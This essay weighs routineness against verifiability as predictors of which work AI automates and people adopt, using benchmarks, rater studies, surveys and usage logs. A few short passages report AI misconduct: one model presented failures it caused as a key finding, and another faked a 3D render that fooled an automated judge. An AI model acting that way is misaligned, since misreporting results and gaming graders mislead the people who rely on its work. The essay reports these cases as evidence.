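| None | None | 100 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 20% | 50 points | 33 points |
| 20% | None | 28 points | 67 points |

When the labels for routineness and verifiability are equally noisy, the property that actually matters ranks first, but the other still seems to matter. Using ten times as many tasks would give the same estimates with narrower margins of error, which would make the mistaken conclusion that both matter look more certain.

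Routineness may well be a noisier measure than verifiability. Jeong reports correlations from −0.08 to 0.73 among five established routineness indices, which should agree much more closely if they measure the same property. A regression that compares one of these indices with the newer RL index could therefore favour verifiability even if routineness were the true cause. If the verifiability score were the noisier one, the regression could wrongly favour routineness.

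Having a second rater label the tasks independently helps, but only if the two raters make different mistakes. If each mislabels a fifth of the tasks at random, they agree on 68% of them, and only about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. In the example, keeping only the tasks they agree on gives apparent effects of 63 points for routineness and 35 for verifiability, which ranks the two correctly.

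### How far to trust AI raters

Language models now do much of the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied Eloundou and colleagues' rubric with three frontier models. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the tasks, and one model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's. The estimated effect on jobs in American counties ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model's scores Yin and colleagues used. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they suggest that the models may disagree because nobody has settled what "exposure" means, and recommend that researchers report results from several models.

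The RL index looks much steadier. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Between any two of the three models, occupation scores correlate at about 0.97 and task scores at between 0.87 and 0.90. Part of this stability comes from physical tasks, which score zero. Their reported averages and spread imply that the difference between physical and digital work accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in task scores. Two raters who agreed perfectly on which tasks are physical, and on nothing else, would therefore have task scores that correlate at about 0.8. The comparison of routineness with verifiability depends on how well the models agree about digital tasks.

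Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right. Gan had a language model rate how far each O*NET task consists of producing something as opposed to judging it, then asked four people to rate a random 200 of the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, two people's ratings differed by an average of 24 points, and their correlation was only 0.52. The model's ratings matched the average of the four people at 0.81, and predicted the average of any three better than the fourth person's ratings did. Two other AI raters, which scored a separate set of 500 tasks, agreed with each other at 0.99, which may mean that they are accurate or that they share the same misreadings.

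Some disagreements between measures are about values or definitions, and better rating can't settle them. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. They found that the largest gap between their index and Eloundou and colleagues' came from tasks that AI could speed up only with software that doesn't exist yet. Data can't settle how much credit to give these tasks, but that choice determined whether the new index counted more or fewer exposed workers than the older one. The equal weights in the RL index are a similar choice.

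Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, found that several exposure measures differ markedly and averaged five to give career advisers a steadier signal. The average is useful for someone choosing a degree. But like the 2018 rubric, it would mix the properties that a researcher comparing routineness with verifiability needs to keep apart.

### Which tasks can separate the accounts

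Tasks that are non-routine but easy to check are the most useful for testing whether routineness or verifiability better predicts automation, and programming and mathematics have the most of them. There are enough such tasks for a statistical test. If even a tenth of the 10,045 digital tasks were routine or easy to check but not both, about 1,000 tasks would be informative.

Relying on programmers is a weak test because they differ from other workers in many ways besides having tests to check their work. They use computers all day, they like new tools, and AI developers build products for themselves first. A sound test would also need non-routine, checkable work from other occupations, such as designing electronic circuits, where a simulator shows whether a design works.

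Work that is routine but slow to check is less common, and which explanation it tests depends on whether a person or a program does the checking. Gan classes proofreaders, for example, among the more routine white-collar occupations. An editor can quickly confirm a misspelling, but can't tell whether the proofreader missed others without rereading the whole text. A developer, however, can plant errors in clean text and score a model on how many it finds. Like copying from paper forms, proofreading is therefore slow for a person to check but easy for a program to score in training. If AI automates it early, that counts against the view that ease of human checking determines which tasks are automated, but doesn't distinguish between routineness and machine checkability as explanations.

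To separate the effects of routineness and machine-checkability using routine tasks, a researcher would need tasks that lack even an answer key for training. An example is applying a written policy to messy claim files when nobody trusts the past decisions. Few such tasks exist, because anyone who knows the rules can usually make an answer key by applying them carefully to a sample. So the comparison depends largely on non-routine work that programs can score.

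None of these studies puts a routineness score, a verifiability score and their product into one regression, and apparently no other study has either. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) comes closest. It measures how well each occupation's tasks match about 888,000 instructions for AI agents that people have shared on GitHub, a site for publishing code. This measure has a rank correlation of 0.56 with an earlier version of the RL index. The paper also compares the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk with the half of occupations that have the most agent-building. The occupations in both groups make up 33% of those in at least one.

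Lee and colleagues interpret the 0.33 overlap as a sign that agents are spreading to different occupations from those that earlier forecasts named. Two unrelated groups that each held half the occupations would also overlap this much, because a quarter of all occupations would fall in both groups and three-quarters in at least one, and a quarter divided by three-quarters is 0.33. The earlier forecasts therefore predicted where people build agents about as well as chance, while the RL index predicted it moderately well. But Frey and Osborne's estimates measure automation risk in general, and the study does not compare the two predictors on the same scale.

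Most of the data needed to properly test routineness against verifiability is already public. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have released their scores for every task, and so has Jeong. A researcher would have to rate routineness again, asking only whether a person could write down the steps of the task, and use the verification score alone instead of the whole index.

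## Where AI has improved fastest

Research mathematics is the clearest example of non-routine work that a program can check. Under the routine account, computers would assist mathematicians but not take over their problem-solving. Jason Wei's verifier's law predicts instead that AI will master the checkable part of the work early.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

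In November Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large grid quickly because subtracting one row from another doesn't change the answer, so it can fill much of the grid with zeros. Subtracting rows does change the permanent, and the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a widely used proof checker.

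To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean accepts each step only if it follows from a definition, an earlier result or a rule of logic. For example, a proof that two even numbers add up to an even number can start from the definition of an even number as twice a whole number. The two numbers are then 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and their sum is 2m + 2n. The proof rewrites this as 2(m + n), and Lean confirms that a law of arithmetic allows it. Since m + n is a whole number, the sum is even. Research proofs are much longer, but Lean checks each step in the same mechanical way.

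Lean can't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended, so people have to read the definitions. If someone defined an even number as twice some number and forgot to rule out fractions, 3 would count as even. Lean would still accept the theorem that two even numbers add up to an even number, but the theorem would be trivial because every number would be even.

In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Verifying a computer-checked proof takes much less work than reading it. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased.

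AI has also become faster at translating known proofs into formal ones. In September Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Its newer models did the job in 30 hours, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. The later system was about nine times as fast but used roughly 1,000 agents, so better models explain only part of the gain. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cautions that formalising a known proof differs from discovering a new one. The October and November results are discoveries, and they are strong evidence against routineness as a predictor of what AI can do.

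OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts fit the verifiability account well, but only about 45% came with proof code, by the count of the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. People have to read the other 400 or so to check them. If each takes an expert twenty hours, the reading will take about 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The model can evidently produce research in a form that no program can check, which supports Yegon Kim's argument that skill at checkable problems carries over to others.

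Scores on mathematics tests have risen too. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check against a key. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both fields have automatic checks, so the models' different strengths must have a cause other than verifiability, such as what each developer chose to train for.

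### The same models, judged by people

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested leading models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt per task without help.

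Epoch's staff graded the models' work against a rubric of what they expect from a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

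*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on office work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that need judgment. This may support verifiability, but 11 tasks are too few to be sure. Clearly defined tasks are also easier to explain to the model, and Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* would predict the same pattern for that reason alone. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Both accounts predicted this, since making a standard chart is fairly routine and anyone can check one at a glance.

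Programming allows a closer comparison, because people can review the same code that automatic tests check. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the passing code by hand, none of it was ready to use as it stood. Common faults were missing documentation and inadequate tests for the new code. In a larger METR study in 2026, maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. METR adjusted this figure because the maintainers also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

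The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may well write tidier code. The comparison still shows why a test score can exaggerate ability at the whole job. The models were most capable at the part of the job that a program could score, even though the rest of the job is closely related to that part.

### Freelance projects

The strongest evidence against machine-checkability as the main predictor comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

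| Date | Best model | Projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 of 240 (2.5%) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 of 240 (15.8%) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 of 240 (41.3%) |

Hinchcliffe takes the November figure from Anthropic, which reported 21.3% for its own Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose about sixteenfold in a year, on work that no program can reliably grade.

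Defenders of the verifiability account can reply that the skills are checkable even if the projects aren't. An agent designs an engagement ring by writing code and operating 3D software, and developers can score practice at both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. This practice probably explains part of the rise. But if every success on an uncheckable task is credited to skills learned on checkable ones, no result could count against the account.

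The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models still can't transcribe music, which is quick work for a skilled professional, but can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Verifier's law suggests that models would learn transcription first, because a developer can score a transcription against the published sheet music, while a picture's quality is a matter of taste. The supply of training data may be a better explanation, since the internet has far more captioned pictures than recordings matched to their scores.

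The index has also shown how hard it is to replace human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens and inspects the files as a client would, and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a bathroom render with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was crude, but a judge has to open the model in the right software to see that.

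The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which is good enough for tracking progress. But training requires a reward that identifies the best of several attempts at the same project, and a judge that scores attractive fakes highly would train a model to make more of them.

Scale Labs reports that three human evaluators decide each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement. That rate is weak evidence of reliability when almost every project fails, because two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them. A high agreement rate will be stronger evidence now that the best model passes two projects in five.

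AI models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, than on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons, and the same model completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. People judged both, so the way of checking can't explain the gap. GDPval tasks mostly ask for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while many freelance projects need specialised software and many hours of work. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so current performance on the benchmark is harder to state.

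### Ordinary tasks from thousands of jobs

Freelance projects are a small and unusual part of the economy. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, used a much broader sample in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew on more than 10,000 O*NET tasks that involve text at least in part. Regardless of how easy the tasks were to check, they kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.

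For each task they wrote two realistic examples, such as a specific report with specific figures, and had five models attempt each. People with experience of the job rated the results from 1 to 9, where 7 means the work is minimally sufficient and a manager would accept it without edits, and 9 means it is of superior quality. Their preliminary results use more than 17,000 ratings on over 3,000 tasks.

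In the MIT data, where the newest model is GPT-5, the share of tasks reaching a score of 7 rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025, among tasks that take a person three or four hours. That is fast, but much slower than progress on the Remote Labor Index. The odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure, rose from 1 to 1.9 on the MIT tasks in those five quarters. On the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, they rose 27-fold in about a year, from 0.026 to 0.70. People judged the work in both cases, so how quickly AI seems to improve depends heavily on the choice of tasks and the period.

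Success also depended surprisingly little on how long a task takes. The fitted relationship for all models together is:

chance of success = e^x / (1 + e^x), where x = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(minutes)

AI has an estimated 62% chance of doing minimally sufficient work on a 100-minute task and a 54% chance on a 1,000-minute task. It reaches superior quality on about 27% of 100-minute tasks.

This contrasts with METR's work on 170 research and software tasks, where success falls steeply as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave, because a slightly better model succeeds at tasks that its predecessors nearly always failed, and they call the flat pattern a rising tide. The Center for AI Safety also found that success did not fall with task length on the Remote Labor Index. Progress on software may therefore be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

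But the flat line might partly result from human checking. Some of the MIT tasks take a person a week or more, and a rater is unlikely to spend days checking the answer. Raters can more easily miss mistakes in long work, which would raise the apparent success rate on long tasks. A program that runs every test would not become less thorough as the work got longer.

Mertens and colleagues found that AI's average success rate on text-based tasks ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. Legal work is non-routine and hard to check, so its low rate fits both the routineness and verifiability explanations. The high rate for maintenance and repair is more surprising, because most studies rate these jobs as barely exposed to AI. Much of the work is physical, but AI seems to handle the paperwork well.

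### Forecasts, proteins and prose

Some capabilities, such as forecasting, have improved quickly even though checking the results is slow or impossible to automate. Nobody can check a prediction about next spring until then, and even then the outcome is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good, since an event with a 30% chance sometimes happens.

Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21 in the long run, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22. Chance can easily hide so small a difference, which would reach twice its standard error only after about 340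 questions.

AI nearly matched professional forecasters in 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

AI's improvement at forecasting counts against the idea that long feedback delays keep AI from learning a task. It is weaker evidence against the idea that AI automates machine-checkable tasks first, because developers don't have to wait for new outcomes. Thousands of past questions already have answers, and a model can practise on those it hasn't read about. The delay still matters to a person who has to act on a forecast now, which is another reason to separate checking in training from checking in use.

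Protein designs have to be tested in a laboratory. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 lab-made proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped to design, or about 11%, bound to their targets. That success rate would be useless for drafting contracts, but a laboratory can make and test many proteins at once and discard the failures. If each design has the same independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds. These tests are slower than checks a computer can run, but they are objective and cost little per design. A protein that binds must still be shown to be safe and effective before it can become a drug, which takes years.

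Fluent writing is harder for the verifiability account to explain, because models learned it mostly by imitating people. So is translation, because developers had huge collections of documents that people had already translated. Models were already good at both when reinforcement learning on checkable problems became common. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) compares a video that Fable 5.2 made from a single request with a human expert's work. Mollick still finds gaps in the model's abilities, but they are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

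The record so far fits the weaker claim that imitation can bring AI close to expert level, but that AI goes well past experts only where it can practise on work that can be reliably checked. In mathematics, it has solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In forecasting it has matched professionals, and in writing and design it is close to them. Exceptions may appear soon, since the models that write prose also practise on proofs, and what they learn there may carry over.

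### Other explanations for the same record

Computers can check code and mathematics, but people have also published enormous amounts of both, and coding tools earn AI developers a lot of money. Either the published material or the revenue could explain the progress, even if verifiability had no effect.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution may explain this. Our ancestors evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so nearly everyone is good at both and machines have a lot to match. Mathematics is so recent that people's ability varies widely. Schaal therefore treats large differences between people as a sign that a task will be easy for AI. The index combines this with the amount of data available, the tacit knowledge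 needed, and how much better suited the brain is to the task than a neural network.

In Schaal's index, which covers about 19,000 O*NET tasks, management, science and engineering jobs are the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs the least. The index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure, but is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with indices that predate language models. Language models supplied the ratings in Schaal's index and many of those in Eloundou and colleagues' measure, so the agreement between the two isn't evidence that Schaal is right about what AI can do.

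Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index makes a prediction that differs from the verifiability account's. It ranks chief executives low, while Schaal ranks management near the top. So far, Epoch's results lean towards the low ranking, because the models did worst where the work needed judgment. But planning a research project is only loosely similar to running a firm.

Robotics is a good test of verifiability, because the results are often easy to check. A camera can show whether the cup is on the shelf, and a simulator can repeat the attempt thousands of times. If verifiability were enough, robots should have improved early, but they didn't, as Moravec's paradox predicts. That may be changing. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to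 43% in the three months to November. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of systems built for robots, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Comparing tasks that have plenty of data with tasks that have an automatic check helps to separate these explanations.

| Task | Plenty of examples to learn from? | Can a program check it? | AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translation | Yes | No | Near expert |
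| Formal proof | Few | Yes | Beyond experts on some problems |
| Handling objects with a robot | Few | Often | Weak, but improving fast |
| Designing a research project | Some | No | Below Epoch's employee standard |

Formal proof is the most useful evidence for the verifiability account. People had written far less in Lean than in ordinary programming languages, so abundant examples can't fully explain why AI became good at it. Developers could have a model generate its own practice material and use Lean to score it. But AI also learned a lot of mathematics from ordinary textbooks and papers, so formal proof doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability.

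Commercial value explains some of AI's progress that checkability doesn't. Developers have strong reasons to improve coding, because it brings in customers and speeds up their own research. But mathematics brings in little revenue directly, and AI has advanced further there than in almost any other field. Legal work pays very well and came last in the MIT study. Commercial value probably affects how hard developers work on a task, and whether someone can check the result affects how much that work improves AI's performance.

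### Which tasks become benchmarks

The objection to Wei's evidence is that benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to grade. It applies widely, because most of what people know about AI progress comes from benchmarks. Hong and colleagues list this preference as one reason benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects.

Suppose there are 1,000 checkable tasks and 1,000 uncheckable ones, and AI can do half of each. Benchmarks cover 200 of the checkable tasks and 20 of the uncheckable ones, and AI solves 100 and 10 of these. Checkable tasks then make up 91% of its successes, even though checkability made no difference to whether it succeeded. A fair comparison uses the success rate within each group, which is 50% for both. Even that comparison would be poor if the 20 tasks representing all uncheckable work had been picked for being hard.

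Benchmark authors often pick hard tasks, because a benchmark that models already pass attracts little interest. The Remote Labor Index started at 2.5%, so it had a lot of room to rise. In Epoch's test of the strategy card game Slay the Spire, the model plays through the screen and the game records whether it wins. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of games at base difficulty. At the highest difficulty the best model wins 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. Both results are machine-scored, but AI can look superb or mediocre at the game depending on which difficulty setting is cited.

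Performance also depends on the software around the model. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% with a different one.

Benchmark builders who avoid selecting tasks for being checkable have to select them on some other basis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that picking domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake. They instead chose domains where they expect frontier models to be worth most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. This makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy, but it adds a new bias to a comparison of routineness and verifiability, because developers have probably trained hardest for the same valuable fields.

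The MIT study offers the best way to test this, because its tasks and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's verification scores both draw on O*NET. If MIT FutureTech releases its ratings for individual tasks, a researcher could match them to the verification scores. If success rose from, say, 55% on the least checkable tasks to 75% on the most checkable ones, with routineness and data held fixed, verifiability would track capability in ordinary office work. If success stayed at 60% throughout, that would suggest mathematics is a special case. The researcher would need new ratings of 2026 models, because training on checkable problems should have the largest effect on the newest models.

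## What people and firms hand over to AI at work

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, estimate that 45% of American workers used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material on request) for their jobs in May 2026. In about four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had a usage rate above 70% among the people doing it. People don't use AI for much of the work it could do, so whether routineness or verifiability predicts what people use AI for is a separate question from whether either predicts what AI can do.

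### Asking American workers about each task

Bick and colleagues pooled four rounds of a survey between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 13,900 workers. Because a survey can't ask people about thousands of tasks, they showed each worker the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for their occupation and asked which of these they did and which they regularly used AI for.

Among people who read documents for technical information, 61% used AI to do it. The figure was the same for preparing research reports and slightly lower for designing computer systems. No respondent used AI to record repairs or arrange deliveries, although both tasks are fairly rule-bound and mostly involve handling information.

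Bick and colleagues then checked how well Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores predict adoption. Across tasks, the scores explain from 7% of the variation in adoption rates (in the version that assumes the least capable AI) to 44% (in the version that assumes the most capable). The table shows some of the occupations where the best-performing version's predictions were furthest off.

| Occupation | Predicted to use AI | Actually use AI |
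|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The routineness and verifiability accounts both predict that AI will reach clerical jobs early. Data entry keyers and claims clerks rank in the top ten on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of training feasibility, but only a minority of each group uses AI. Chief executives score low on the same index, yet four in five use AI.

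Some of the gaps are probably noise. Bick and colleagues include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate of 61% among 20 people could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The largest gaps also tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated, so the gap for construction equipment operators may mean very little. The clerical pattern is more reliable because it appears in six related occupations.

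The clerical pattern is less clear. The survey counts only AI use that workers know about. If a firm's software uses AI to sort incoming forms, the clerk who handles the rest may not realise it. A firm that uses AI to answer its phones may no longer employ a receptionist who could be surveyed. Low adoption among clerks is therefore good evidence of what clerks choose to do with AI, but weak evidence of how much clerical work firms have automated.

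### Repetitive and abstract work in Europe

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, measured the content of people's jobs directly through face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% of the workers used AI, ranging from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

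Henseke built two scores from the workers' answers. The abstract score reflects problem-solving, learning, complex tasks, difficult decisions and the use of foreign languages. The routine score reflects how monotonous and repetitive the tasks are, not whether anyone could write down the rules for them.

The analysis tests whether people in exposed occupations are more likely to use AI when their work has these features. After controlling for skills, industry and type of workplace, adoption is 4.9 percentage points higher in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher. Among employees in the same occupation, this link is 1.9 points stronger for those whose work is one standard deviation more abstract. For repetitive work, the link is 0.5 points weaker, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These figures don't show whether repetitive work directly lowers use, because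 they measure only how strongly exposure is linked to use.

The result is evidence against the popular idea that AI is adopted first for repetitive work. It is weaker evidence against the account that Autor and colleagues proposed. Lawyers and engineers using AI as a tool is roughly what they predicted for computers, and the European survey measured only whether people use AI, not whether it does the task for them. The survey didn't measure verifiability.

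### Seven traits and four million conversations

*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* relates the traits of tasks to AI use in four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had already matched the conversations to O*NET tasks. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each task from 1 to 10 on 35 features, five for each of seven traits: routineness, cognitive demand, social intelligence, creativity, domain knowledge, complexity and decision-making.

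People used Claude more for tasks that involve generating ideas (a rank correlation of 0.17) and processing information (0.16). They used it less for tasks with predictable outcomes (−0.14) and for tasks done repeatedly in the same way (−0.13). Use barely varied with a task's social demands. Average use was lowest for highly routine operational tasks and highest for complex problem-solving.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.17 means that the need for ideas explains about 3% of the differences in how tasks rank. The analysis also covers only 3,514 of the more than 18,000 tasks in O*NET. All 3,514 have some recorded Claude use, so the analysis compares tasks that people often use Claude for with tasks that they occasionally use it for. A trait that kept people from using Claude at all would barely show up in this comparison.

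The routineness score is also partly circular. It averages five features, including how often people repeat the task, how closely they follow procedures, and how susceptible the task is to automation, which is part of what the score is supposed to predict. Verifiability isn't among the seven traits. The closest feature is whether outcomes are predictable, since a result is easier to judge when people know what to expect, and use was lower for predictable tasks. On balance, the study is mild evidence against routineness as a predictor of what people bring to a chatbot, and it hardly tests verifiability.

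### What chat logs leave out

A count of conversations doesn't show how many people use AI for a task. Bick and colleagues express the relationship as a product:

chats about a task = share of all work × adoption rate × chats per use

Suppose, with invented figures, that writing grant applications makes up 1% of work, 60% of the people who do it use AI for it, and each application takes one chat. Answering customer queries makes up 6% of work, 20% of the people who do it use AI for it, and each query takes two chats. Multiplying the three figures for each task gives 0.6 for grant applications and 2.4 for queries. The logs would therefore contain four times as many chats about queries, although the adoption rate for grant applications is three times as high.

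Chat logs don't usually record the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data for a paper, the task that O*NET lists for professors is researching topics in their field. Software that classifies the chat from its text alone will probably label it as analysing data for trends, which isn't on the professors' list. Bick and colleagues find that more than 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten most common tasks account for between 46% and 61% of use in the chat logs of three AI companies, compared with 22% in the survey.

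The sources therefore disagree about which tasks people use AI for. The survey's figures correlate at 0.34 with Anthropic's, 0.11 with OpenAI's and 0.10 with Microsoft's, and the companies' figures correlate with one another at only 0.08 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement is real, because the products attract different users. But the misfiling probably affects the seven-trait study, because chats filed under general activities, such as designing computer systems, will make AI use look more common for tasks with the same traits as those activities.

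A more serious gap for the argument about human checking is that the logs stop when the conversation ends. A lawyer who asks Claude for a contract clause and copies it into a document may read it three times or not at all, and the transcript would be the same either way. The logs do record users asking Claude for feedback on their own work, but to find out whether anyone checked Claude's work, researchers would have to ask the user or track what happened to the document.

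### Chat windows and company systems

Anthropic publishes the most detailed records of AI use in its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025. The Index separates chats on Claude's website from requests that companies' software sends to Claude through a programming interface (API). It also classifies exchanges as automation or augmentation. Automation includes exchanges where the user only passes back corrections, while augmentation includes those where the user asks Claude for an explanation or feedback.

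The January edition, by Anthropic (2026), describes use in November 2025.

| | Claude's website | Companies' systems (API) |
|---|---|---|
| Main way of working | 52% augmentation, 45% automation | Mostly automation |
| Computing and mathematics tasks | 34% | 46% |
| Correcting errors in software, the commonest task | 6% | About 10% |
| Ten commonest tasks together | 24% | 32% |

Office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points in three months to 13% of API use. Companies used Claude for managing email, processing documents, updating customer records and scheduling. The low use among clerks in the American survey may therefore reflect who operates the AI more than whether it does clerical work. This fits the fixed-cost argument, which is strongest for AI built into a company's systems.

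Software is still by far the largest use in company systems, and it is the main example of non-routine work that a program can check. Taken at face value, the API data support verifiability as the predictor for the largest use and routineness for a smaller one. But Anthropic's customers do not represent firms in general, and many come to it for coding. The counts also favour code because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, splits one job into many small requests, each of which counts as a separate task (Anthropic 2026, March edition).

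Two other uses at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. One was sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting unsolicited emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. Nobody can write down the rules for a good sales email, and a program can't tell whether one is good before it goes out. But a bad one does little harm, and a firm sends thousands and can count the replies, so volume and low stakes explain the use of AI for sales outreach better than routineness or verifiability does.

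The measured share of automation can depend on how requests are classified. A request from a company's system looks automated if no person replies to Claude, even when a clerk reads the draft in another program before sending it. Anthropic found that automation in the API data fell sharply by February, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. On the website, the split between automation and augmentation barely moved, with augmentation at 53%.

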